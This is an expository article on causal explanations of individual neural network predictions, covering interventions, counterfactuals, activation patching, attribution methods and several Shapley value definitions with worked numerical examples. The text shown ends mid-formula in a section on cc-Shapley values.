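# Causal explanations of individual neural network predictions and the assumptions behind them

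## What a causal explanation of one prediction claims

A causal explanation of a neural network prediction identifies the input, concept or internal state that made the network give a particular output. The evidence for it comes from an experiment in which someone changes the candidate cause and observes or computes the new output. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned during training until the outputs fit a set of examples. The input may be an image, a loan application or the text of a prompt, and the output a label, a score or the next word of a reply. Anyone who has the model can read its weights, but a rejected loan applicant could not learn the reason for the decision by reading several billion numbers.

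Methods for causal explanation draw on causal inference, the study of how to learn about cause and effect from observations and experiments, and especially on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, a survey by Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020), uses the credit case as an example. The applicant wants to know whether the system would have made the same decision if their race or gender had been different. Methods that consider only correlations cannot answer this question, because they do not estimate how changing an input would change the output.

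The question "Why this output?" can mean three things: what goes together with the output across many cases, what changes the output on average, or what would have changed it in this case. Pearl calls these association, intervention and counterfactual.

An example in Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows the difference between association and intervention. An algorithm takes two inputs and returns the first: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If we observe that the second input is 1, we can predict the output with certainty, so E[Y | X₂ = 1] = 1. But setting the second input to 1 while the first varies as usual has no effect on the output, so its expected value is still 1/2. In Pearl's notation, E[Y | do(X₂ = 1)] = 1/2.

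### A network as a structural causal model

The do( ) notation has an exact meaning inside a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each. Each equation computes its variable from the variable's direct causes and from background factors, which the model takes as given. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) writes such a model as M = ⟨U, V, F, P(u)⟩, where U is the set of background factors, V is the set of variables that the equations determine, F is the set of equations, and P(u) is the probability of each setting u of the background factors. Work such as *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) calls a particular setting u a "context". Once the context is fixed, the equations determine every other value in turn.

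An intervention do(Z = z′) replaces the equation for Z with the constant z′ and leaves all other equations unchanged. Variables that come before Z keep their values, and variables that depend on Z take new ones.

An ordinary feedforward network, in which information flows only from input to output, has this form. It consists of layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. McGrath and colleagues treat the input as the context, the activations and the output as the variables, and the network's arithmetic as the equations. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, does the same for a three-step network, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂), and notes that the input and the intervention together determine every activation and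 the output, with no further randomness. This does not imply that the network has learned causes in the world or reasons about them, and McGrath and colleagues explicitly say that they are not claiming it does.

### One case and many cases

Take a network small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs and two internal neurons, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and its output is y = 3h₁ + h₂. For the input (2, 1) both neurons have the value 1 and the output is 4. For the input (0, 1) the first neuron is at 0, the second at 1, and the output is 1. Two interventions then give these results:

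| Intervention | Input (2, 1), original output 4 | Input (0, 1), original output 1 | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(h₁ = 0) | output 1, effect −3 | output 1, effect 0 | −1.5 |
| do(x₂ = 0) | output 6, effect +2 | output 0, effect −1 | +0.5 |

The middle columns hold individual effects. The individual effect of changing Z from z to z′ in context u is Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z)). When z is the value Z already had, the second term is the original output. The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over many cases. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output by half a point on average, but it doesn't have that effect on either input, and for one of them it lowers the output.

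In medicine and the social sciences, the effect of a treatment on one person usually cannot be measured. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) gives the standard formulation. Person i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) without it, and the individual effect is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). A person either takes the drug or does not, so one of the two outcomes is never observed. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is why they mostly estimate averages. With a neural network, both outcomes can be observed by running the same input through it twice, once unchanged and once with a change. This is possible because, as *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) puts it, "the causal system is the predictor itself".

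Averages remain useful for claims about a network's general behavior, provided that researchers specify the population they average over. Asiaee writes an average effect as an expectation over two distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. For example, a test might give each of a set of internal values a probability p of being replaced by its value on another input. At p = 0.1 the test measures the network's behavior under mild disturbance, and at p = 0.5 under severe disturbance. The two averages measure different effects even if the rest of the experiment is the same.

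### Three levels of question about a refusal

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what interpretability research can justify, applies Pearl's three levels to a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests. Users sometimes get around this training with prompts known as jailbreaks.

At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, records whether the model refuses each one, and checks whether the activations h at some layer predict the answer y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, the researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer represents or computes refusal. An earlier layer may encode some other property that drives both the activations and the refusal. Joshi and colleagues describe an example involving the language model BERT. Simple classifiers could read a word's part of speech from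 BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, yet when researchers removed the information such classifiers use, BERT's performance at its own task hardly changed.

To answer an interventional question, the researcher replaces the activations with chosen values h̃, runs the rest of the network, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary refusal rate. If the rate changes, then intervening on these activations affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that they are the only refusal mechanism, since other paths through the network may also produce refusals. It also does not show that the result will hold for untested jailbreaks.

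A counterfactual question is about one run of a model. Suppose the model received the prompt x₀, had the activations h₀ and gave the harmful answer y₀. We can then ask which change to the activations would have made it refuse. The answer supports a claim only about this forward pass (this one computation from input to output).

Joshi and colleagues add the rule that evidence from one level does not support claims at the next. In a pilot study, they annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method justified. That figure depends on how the annotators map verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" onto the three levels, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the verbs may just be a convention in the field. The mismatch is still easy to see in the BERT case, where "decodable" is treated as if it meant "used".

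### Whether anyone can check a counterfactual about a prompt

Joshi and colleagues go further, arguing that counterfactual claims about a prompt remain "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In their example, a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris", and the question is what it would have answered if its layer 5 activations had been those it computes for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps. Abduction infers the background factors from the observed run. Action sets the variable to its new value. Prediction recomputes the outcome with the background factors held at their inferred values. They argue that activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, performs the action step but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction.

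This is too pessimistic for the numbers the network itself computes. The structural model that the argument requires is the network, which McGrath and colleagues describe as a causal model known "with complete certainty", down to single parameters. The abduction step requires no inference because the only background factor is the prompt, which is known. Prediction means running the remaining layers. If the altered run ranks "Rome" first, then the model would have ranked "Rome" first had layer 5 held those values, and anyone with the weights can repeat the check. An average over many prompts is the mean of such individual results, so the evidence for the second level here consists of answers at the third.

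Three limits apply even here, and the first comes from sampling. A chat model computes a probability for every possible next word, and software then draws one at random, so the random draw is also a background factor. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that two causal models can agree on the result of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. Suppose that the model's first word either refuses or consents, and that an intervention lowers the probability of refusal from 0.51 to 0.49. The software chooses the word by drawing a number between 0 and 1. One sampler always assigns the low end of the range to refusal, so numbers below 0.51 produce refusal in the original run and numbers below 0.49 do in the altered run, and the answer changes for 2% of draws. Another sampler assigns the low end to whichever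 word is likelier, so numbers below 0.51 produce refusal in the original run and consent in the altered run, and every answer changes. Both samplers produce the same refusal rates in each run, so counting refusals cannot distinguish them.

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore assume a particular sampler. It adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution to each word's score and picks the word with the highest total. Given a finished text, their algorithm infers random numbers that could have produced it and reuses them to generate text from the altered model. On models such as GPT2-XL, they found that interventions aimed at gender also changed completions unrelated to gender. They justify their choice of sampler by precedent and simplicity, but a different sampler would give different counterfactual texts. An operator who logs the actual sampler and its random numbers does not need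 this assumption.

Another limit is that computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering analysis by an AI company, a language model's forward pass gives identical results for identical batches of requests. But the load on a server changes how many requests it processes together, and therefore the order of addition. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, with the model always choosing its most probable word. Results varied substantially in the 16-bit format BF16 and hardly at all in 32-bit arithmetic. An exact comparison of two runs therefore needs the same hardware, precision and batch size. Otherwise, rounding may account for part of the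 difference.

Finally, some counterfactuals concern a network that nobody has trained. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) examines what a model would have predicted for a given case if its developers had used a different training setting, such as another optimization method. This requires a new training run for each setting. For large networks that takes too much compute, so the fundamental problem of causal inference applies again.

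### What the numbers stand for

Joshi and colleagues' doubts have more force when an explanation uses words that do not occur in the network's equations. "Had the model been thinking of a different city, it would have said Rome" cannot be checked in the same way as a sentence about layer 5 in the Eiffel Tower run. The Colosseum activations may differ from the Eiffel Tower ones in much besides the city, such as the type of building, its age and the words themselves, and the altered run shows the effect of replacing all of these together. Joshi and colleagues say that even a sound counterfactual about layer 5 would not establish that the layer encodes location.

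Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) argue in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* that a network's weights already give a correct causal model of it, but that telling a person a certain neuron caused the network to detect a pedestrian is of little use, because the person would rather ask about the pedestrian's head. A head is a concept, a property that a person can name but that no single input number represents, and the network has no variable for it that a researcher could intervene on.

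The choice of name can also depend on the observer's coordinates. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) studies small networks that sort points in a plane into four quadrants. If the relevant properties are the signs of x and y, a neuron that computes max(0, x) responds to one property, and a neuron that computes max(0, x + y) mixes two. In rotated axes, the same weights can be read the opposite way, with the second neuron responding to one property and the first mixing two. Bleher concludes that "any assignment of semantics is necessarily ours". The effects of silencing either neuron can be computed in both descriptions and don't favor either one.

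Changing the concept in the input is also difficult. To measure how much praise for the food in a restaurant review contributed to a rating, we would need a version of the review that differed only in its opinion of the food, and no such text exists. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes this as a version of the fundamental problem of causal inference and uses approximations that people write or that come from similar texts. We can compute the network's response to each approximation exactly, but deciding whether that text is the right counterfactual takes judgment.

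Changing a network's input is likewise different from changing the thing that input describes. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the textbook example of ice cream and drowning. If a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales, raising the sales figure causes it to predict more drownings, but closing the ice cream stalls would not prevent any. The paper derives conditions under which an input's effect on the prediction indicates a direct cause in the world: the data must reflect the causal structure faithfully, the model must reproduce the probabilities in the data precisely, the inputs must include no consequences of the outcome, and no relevant variable may be missing. Few applications can be shown to meet all of these conditions. If there are unobserved causes, some inputs that affect the prediction may be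 wrongly identified as direct causes.

Joshi and colleagues are therefore right about counterfactuals about honesty, location or the applicant's real circumstances, but their claim is wrong if they also mean it to apply to the network's own activations and scores.

### Choices that every method makes

Because the rerun is exact, two sound methods can disagree about the same prediction only if they measure different things. A few decisions determine what each method measures.

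A causal explanation of one prediction depends partly on the choice of variables, which can be input numbers, words, neurons, whole layers or concepts. McGrath and colleagues intervened on entire layers because nobody knows how best to group neurons, and they acknowledge that layers are probably too coarse.

A causal explanation also depends on the intervention and the replacement value. Janzing and colleagues observe that it makes no sense to ask how far an input is responsible for an output without saying what the input should have been instead. Common replacements are zero, an average and a value from another case, and they can give different effects. McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in a language model with those from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between replacements. For experiments that compare two prompts, the textbook *From Approximation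 to Emergence* (2026) advises removing the relevant information from the second prompt and keeping the rest as similar as possible to the first. Otherwise, a patch may restore the output for an accidental reason.

A method must also specify which dependencies to keep. In the small network above, setting x₂ to zero for the input (2, 1) raises the output from 4 to 6 if both neurons respond to the change. If h₁ is held at its original value of 1, the output falls to 3, so the sign of the effect depends on whether h₁ can change. Inputs may also depend on each other. Janzing and colleagues change an input without regard to what accompanies it in the real world, whereas *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes real-world causal relations in the explanation. Inside a network, setting neurons to zero can create a combination of activations that no input could produce. Bleher instead changes the input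 until the chosen neurons are zero and recomputes the other activations from that input. This ensures that an input can produce the resulting state, but it also changes other neurons.

Last, a method needs a criterion for what counts as a cause. It may rank candidates by the size of their effect on a score, or accept only changes that reverse the decision. Suppose the small network approves whenever its output score is at least 3. For the input (2, 1), setting h₁ to zero reverses the approval, while setting x₂ to zero changes the score by 2 points but doesn't reverse the approval. A stricter criterion, due to Joseph Halpern and Pearl, requires an actual cause, which is a minimal set of variables whose values brought about the outcome in this one case.

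Methods also differ in where their candidates come from. Many need a person to supply them, as a pair of contrasting prompts, a set of examples labeled for a concept, or a hypothesis about how the network solves its task. Unsupervised methods find their units of explanation from the activations alone. The best known today are sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set. Joshi and colleagues class a sparse autoencoder's results as associational evidence, because a good reconstruction does not show that the network uses those units or rule out that another set would work as well. Intervening on the units can supply causal evidence. In 2018, Harradon and colleagues trained autoencoders on the layers of image classifiers, changed the learned units one by one, and measured the effect on the classification. The units had no names,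 so a person still had to inspect each one and decide what it represented.

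## Changing input features and choosing what replaces them

A network built for ten inputs needs ten numbers to compute an output, so removing an input feature to find out what it contributed means putting another value in its place. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide a prediction among its inputs. It lists several substitutes, including zero, an average, a value from another case, and ones suited to the type of input, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence.

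The choice of replacement value can reverse an explanation. In the small network used above, y = 3 max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂), replacing x₂ with 0 raised the output for the input (2, 1) from 4 to 6, so x₂ = 1 seems to have lowered the output by 2. If we replace x₂ with 2 instead, the output falls to 2, and x₂ = 1 seems to have raised it by 2. If we use the population average and that average is 1, x₂ seems to have no effect. All three results are correct individual effects, but they compare x₂ = 1 with different alternatives. Researchers who replace activations inside a network face the same choice.

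Attribution methods often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the inputs in the same order. Methods disagree partly because they use different replacement values, but also because they differ in what else they allow to change and in whether they measure one change or average over many.

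### Average causal effects

An early method that set out to be causal averages over many replacements. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat the network as a structural causal model and define the attribution of input i at the value α as

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline(xᵢ).

To compute the first term, we set input i to α, let the other inputs vary as they do in the data, and average the output. The baseline is the average of this quantity over all values of input i between its minimum and maximum, with each value equally likely. An input gets a positive attribution if its value raises the output more than a typical value would.

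Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted an input's attribution not to depend on the values of the other inputs. They criticized Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. For the function y = ab and the reference (2, 2), Integrated Gradients gives a an attribution of about 3.5 at the input (3, 5) but about 51 at (3, 100). They call this misleading because a has the same value in both cases. But changing a from 2 to 3 raises the product by 5 in the first case and by 100 in the second, so the individual effect of a does depend on b, and their objection holds only for someone who wants an average effect.

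Computing that average exactly takes a run over the dataset for every input and every α, so they approximate it. Let μ be the vector of average inputs, with α in place of the average for input i. A second-order Taylor expansion around μ gives

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(∇²f(μ) Σ),

where ∇²f(μ) is the matrix of the network's second derivatives, Σ is the matrix of covariances between the inputs under the intervention, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The first-order terms disappear because deviations from an average cancel out. For a digit classifier with four hidden layers, a shortcut that avoids computing every second derivative cut the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

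The expansion requires a smooth function. The small network above consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the correction term disappears. Suppose that x₂ is 0 or 3 with equal probability and we set x₁ to 2. The outputs are 6 and 3, which average 4.5, but the approximation gives 3, the output at the mean x₂ = 1.5.

The method also assumes that inputs do not cause one another, although hidden factors may make them correlated. Setting one input therefore does not change the distribution of the others, so the covariance matrix Σ can be estimated from the training data, with zeros for the input we set. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defend this assumption for images because a person can paint over one part of a picture without changing the neighboring pixels. The assumption fails for a network that predicts a sequence and takes each output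 as its next input. For such a network, they rerun it on every training sequence with the changed value and re-estimate the averages and covariances.

In one test, they trained a recurrent network on sequences whose label depended on the first three entries. Their method nevertheless gave the third entry an attribution of zero. They then replaced each entry with random noise in a million test sequences. Noise in the first entry changed 1,956 predictions, noise in the second changed 9, and noise in the third changed none. The network had reached 98.94% accuracy without using the third entry, so the zero attribution correctly described the network, though not the rule that generated the labels.

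But the method has a serious weakness as an explanation of one prediction, because α is the only number it uses from the case. Two loan applicants of the same age get the same attribution for age, however much they differ otherwise. Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and each input is 0 or 1 at random. Whatever value we give one input, the average output is 1/2, so every attribution is zero, even though changing either input reverses every prediction.

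### Training a second network to predict the effects

In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) explain individual predictions using the economist Clive Granger's definition of causality, in which x causes y if we can predict y better with all available information than with all of it except x. This definition is risky in general because it assumes that no relevant variable is missing and that the cause comes before the effect. Both conditions hold for a network on deterministic hardware, because only its inputs affect its output.

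For each training example, Schwab and Karlen run the network once on the full input and once with each feature masked, usually by zero or by the feature's average. They compare each output with the correct label and record how much the error grows when feature i is missing:

Δεᵢ = (error without feature i) − (error with all features).

Dividing each Δεᵢ by their sum gives shares that add up to 1. Computing these shares for N examples with p features takes N(p + 1) runs of the original network. A second network is then trained to predict the shares from the input alone. For a new case, one run of the second network predicts all the shares without the correct label.

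These scores measure each feature's contribution to accuracy rather than to the output. Suppose a network wrongly rejects a creditworthy applicant because of a low income. Masking the income reduces the error, so Δε is negative, even though the income caused the rejection. For new cases, the scores are also only predictions of what masking would do, and they may be wrong. Schwab and Karlen address this by training many explanation networks on random resamples of the data and reporting the median score and the spread. On unseen data, the spread correlated strongly with the accuracy of the scores.

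The CXPlain paper tested the method's scores by masking the 10% of pixels that ranked highest in 100 images of digits, and the top 30% in 100 photographs, and measuring how much the network's confidence changed. CXPlain did better than most other methods and ran faster than the others that work for any type of model. But CXPlain also learns from masking, so the test does not show that its scores hold for other replacement values. In images of white digits on black, for example, the background is already zero, so masking with zero cannot reveal that an empty area matters, such as the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

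### Shapley values

Masking one feature at a time can also miss features that affect the output only when they are changed together. Suppose that a network outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and both inputs are 1. Replacing either input with 0 doesn't change the output, so both score zero, although replacing both does change it.

Shapley values solve this problem by measuring an input's contribution in combination with every possible set of other inputs. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the players are the inputs, and the proceeds are the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Imagine that we start with no known inputs and add them one by one in random order. An input's Shapley value is the average change that occurs when it joins:

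φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over all sets S of inputs that do not contain i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order. The value function v(S) is the expected output when we know only the inputs in S.

Shapley values add up to the difference they are meant to divide. An input that never changes v gets zero, two inputs that always change v equally get equal values, and an input's value for the sum of two games is the sum of its values for each game. No other formula has all four properties. In the example where the output is 1 only if exactly one of the two inputs is 1, each input gets a Shapley value of 1/4 when the output is 1, which shows the effect that averaging concealed.

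The results still depend on a reference population. Janzing and colleagues discuss the function f = x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The probability of being 2 is p for x₁ and q for x₂. For the input (2, 2), the Shapley values are 1 − p and 1 − q, so the input that is less often 2 gets more credit, even though the function treats both inputs identically. This makes sense if we want to know why the output differs from the average.

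The four properties also don't define v for a network that needs all its inputs. Three definitions of v are common. Below, X is a random case, x is the case to explain, and R is the set of inputs not in S.

- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. We average the output over cases in which the inputs in S happen to have the same values as in this one.
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. We insert the values of the inputs in S and draw the remaining inputs from the whole population, whatever values we inserted.
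- Causal: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. We set the inputs in S in a causal model of the world, let their effects change the remaining inputs, and then run the network.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who made Shapley values popular with their software package SHAP, proposed the conditional definition in 2017. Because it was hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional one. Sarpong and Commey note that the two definitions give the same values only if the inputs are independent.

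### A worked example with a copied input

The three definitions give different results in the copied-input example used earlier to show the difference between association and intervention. The network returns x₁, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. Both are 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. In the case being explained, both are 1, so the output is 1. The average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the inputs.

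With two inputs there are two orders. Input 1 joins first in one of them and second in the other, so

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})],

and φ₂ has the same form with the inputs exchanged. Under every definition, v(∅) = 0.5 and v({1, 2}) = 1. Knowing that x₁ = 1 fixes the output, so v({1}) = 1 as well. The definitions can disagree only about v({2}), the expected output when we know or set x₂ alone.

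| Definition | v({2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

As before, the expected output is 1 if we observe x₂ = 1 and 0.5 if we set x₂ to 1. The conditional definition uses the expected output of 1, so φ₂ = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25, and φ₁ is the same. The interventional definition uses 0.5 instead, so φ₂ = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0 and φ₁ = ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

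*Causal Shapley Values* introduced the causal definition, which requires an assumption about how the inputs are causally related, because the data are the same whether x₁ causes x₂ or x₂ causes x₁. If x₁ causes x₂, or a hidden third factor causes both, setting x₂ does not affect x₁. The values are then 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as under the interventional definition. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 makes x₁ equal to 1, so the network returns 1 and each input gets 0.25.

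Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed an asymmetric variant that considers only orders in which causes come before effects. If x₂ causes x₁, input 2 must join first and gets the full 0.5, while input 1 gets nothing, even though it is the only input the network uses.

### Explaining the program or the world

Janzing and colleagues defend the values 0.5 and 0. They distinguish the real properties of a person or object from the numbers entered into the program. We can change an entered number without changing the person or object, so an intervention on one input does not change the others. This requires knowing only that the inputs cause the output, which is true of every program. They conclude that a nonzero value for x₂ is a mistake, because the program does not depend on x₂.

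*Causal Shapley Values* responds that such explanations leave out indirect effects. If a genetic marker influences a prediction only through other inputs that it causes, interventional values give it no credit. The paper illustrates this with a model based on decision trees that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the date and the weather. The temperature was about 13 °C on both October 10 and December 3, 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional values explained both predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal values, which were computed assuming that season affects weather, gave credit to both season and temperature and explained the two days differently, because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

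These two definitions are compatible because they concern different changes. Someone who suspects that a lender's network uses an applicant's gender wants to know what happens if only that entry changes, and interventional values are suited to that question. An applicant considering another degree wants to know how the prediction would respond to the degree and everything that follows from it, such as a more senior job. Answering that requires a causal model of the world. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This is true for the degree but too strong for the gender entry, because anyone with access to the network can measure how changing that entry affects the output.

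Conditional values are harder to justify as causal explanations. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) shows that, for two correlated inputs, the conditional value is exactly the average of two asymmetric causal values, one computed assuming that x₁ causes x₂ and the other assuming that x₂ causes x₁. Conditional values therefore treat every correlation as if it were causation in both directions at once. In the copied-input example, assuming that x₁ causes x₂ gives 0.5 and 0, assuming the reverse gives 0 and 0.5, and the average is 0.25 each.

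Rozenfeld also gives a formula for linear models. If f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, and the inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the conditional value of the first input is

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂).

If the model does not use x₁, β₁ is 0 but φ₁ is still ρβ₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach is fundamentally flawed, which is right if the purpose is to find causes. Conditional values describe an association, namely how informative an input is about the output across the population, which someone studying the data may want to know.

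### Inputs that never occur

The main objection to interventional values is that they can depend on the network's output for inputs unlike any in its training data. In the copied-input example, computing v({2}) requires the output for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a combination that never occurs. Rozenfeld's example is a person under 16 with a driver's license. The training data contain no such person, so the network's output may be arbitrary.

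Suppose three networks return x₁, x₂ and the product x₁x₂. When the inputs are always equal, the networks give the same output in every case that occurs, so no test on real data can distinguish them. But their interventional values are (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). This difference is useful to someone who wants to know how each network works, because the networks use different inputs. For someone who cares only about decisions on real cases, however, it means the explanation depends on behavior nobody will ever observe. A developer can even exploit this to hide a model's bias from interventional values by making the model give unbiased outputs on unrealistic inputs.

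Janzing and colleagues tested their position on linear functions, where they take an input's true contribution to be its coefficient times its difference from the average. In one experiment, they drew 4 of the 561 variables in a dataset of smartphone motion measurements, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and repeated this 1,000 times. Interventional values came closer to the true contributions than conditional ones. Because a linear function continues in a straight line outside the data, this experiment could not test what happens when a network's output is erratic there.

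Rozenfeld replies that the problem is practical, since it comes from sparse data or from a model that extrapolates badly, whereas the error in conditional values is one of principle. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, try to fix it. They define a region Z of realistic inputs, for example all those with a probability density above some threshold ε, and discard the rest:

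v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

In practice, a second model classifies inputs as realistic or unrealistic, and the average includes only the realistic ones. If the outputs of two networks differ by at most δ on every input in Z, their values of v also differ by at most δ, regardless of their outputs outside Z.

To test this, Taufiq and colleagues used a function that returned the first of two inputs, whose correlation was 0.85. They checked which input got the larger share in 500 cases. Interventional values gave it to the first input every time. The restricted values gave it to the second in 4% of cases, and conditional values did so in more than 30%. The researchers then changed the function so that, outside a region containing 99.9% of the data, it also depended on the second input. Interventional values now gave the second input the larger share in more than half of the cases,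 and the restricted values did so in about 10%.

The last comparison counts every change from the original function's explanation as an error. That is reasonable if the network will never receive unusual inputs. If it might, the altered function's dependence on the second input matters, and interventional values correctly show it. Taufiq and colleagues note that lowering ε brings the restricted values closer to the interventional ones but makes the restricted values less robust.

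In the copied-input example, restricting the test to realistic inputs hides which input the network uses. The only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If we set x₂ to 1 and discard unrealistic combinations, only (1, 1) remains, so v({2}) = 1 and both inputs get 0.25. The three networks that return x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ all get this same explanation.

### Estimating causal values from data

Causal values avoid many unrealistic combinations because the other inputs respond to the change, but someone has to supply the causal structure and estimate the responses. *Causal Shapley Values* requires a partial causal order, such as season before weather. The user also states whether inputs at the same level share a hidden cause or influence one another. Do-Shapley values, proposed by Yonghan Jung and colleagues in 2022, require a full causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables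 it directly affects. Their value function is v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y can be a real outcome or a network's output.

For n variables there are 2ⁿ sets S, and each may need its own formula. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which age affects education, and both affect seniority and salary. To find the effect of setting education to e, we take the average salary at education e for each age, then average these averages over all ages in the population. Selecting only people with education e would also change the distribution of ages, although giving someone a degree does not change their age. Deriving such a formula for every set, and training models for each part of it, becomes impractical for large graphs.

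Parafita and colleagues instead train a single structural causal model whose equations follow the assumed graph. Once its simulated data match the real data, they set the variables in S, run the equations forward many times, and average the outcomes. This works whenever the answer is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the distribution of the data determine it. Any model with the correct graph that reproduces the distribution exactly then gives the same answer, even if its equations are not the true ones. The proof also assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring, which is false when one input is a copy of another.

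A comparison of four types of causal model used simulated data with known correct values, in 30 repetitions of 1,000 cases each. The models that fit the data better also estimated the do-Shapley values better. A linear model did poorly, while two types based on flexible neural networks did best. Interventional values differed clearly from the correct do-Shapley values, as they should, because they measure something else.

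Parafita and colleagues also developed an algorithm that uses the graph to find and skip redundant computations. If A affects Y only through B, then once B is set, setting A as well changes nothing, so v({A, B}) = v({B}). In random graphs with up to 20 variables, the algorithm made the computation about ten times faster than evaluating every set anew, and twice as fast as only storing earlier results. With 100 variables and 1,000 random orders, explaining one case took 21 minutes and 14 seconds, compared with 25 minutes and 20 seconds with storage alone. There is no gain if every variable affects the output directly, as is the case for a network that takes all the variables in the graph as inputs.

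When Y is a real outcome, do-Shapley values explain only the expected outcome for someone with these characteristics. If the model predicts a salary of 50,000 and the person earns 55,000, the values don't explain the other 5,000. Parafita and colleagues prove that this remainder is the contribution of random noise, provided that the noise simply adds to the salary and no hidden factor affects both the salary and its causes. They leave a fully counterfactual version, which would explain one person's actual outcome, to future research.

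### When the outcome causes the inputs

Many networks predict a cause from its effects, as when they diagnose a disease from test results. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, study this situation with an invented diabetes test for which the patient has failed to fast. Blood glucose G depends on the carbohydrates C eaten at breakfast, on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), and on noise U:

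G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U.

In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast is unrelated to whether a patient has it. Under conditional Shapley values, a large breakfast still counts as evidence against diabetes because it provides another explanation for high glucose. With a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is below 5% if C was 60 and above 95% if C was 20. Statisticians use the term collider bias when two independent causes become associated once we know their common effect.

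Martin and Haufe remove the bias by intervening on the other inputs, while still only observing the input whose importance they measure. In place of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), their cc-Shapley values use

E[Y | Xᵢ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

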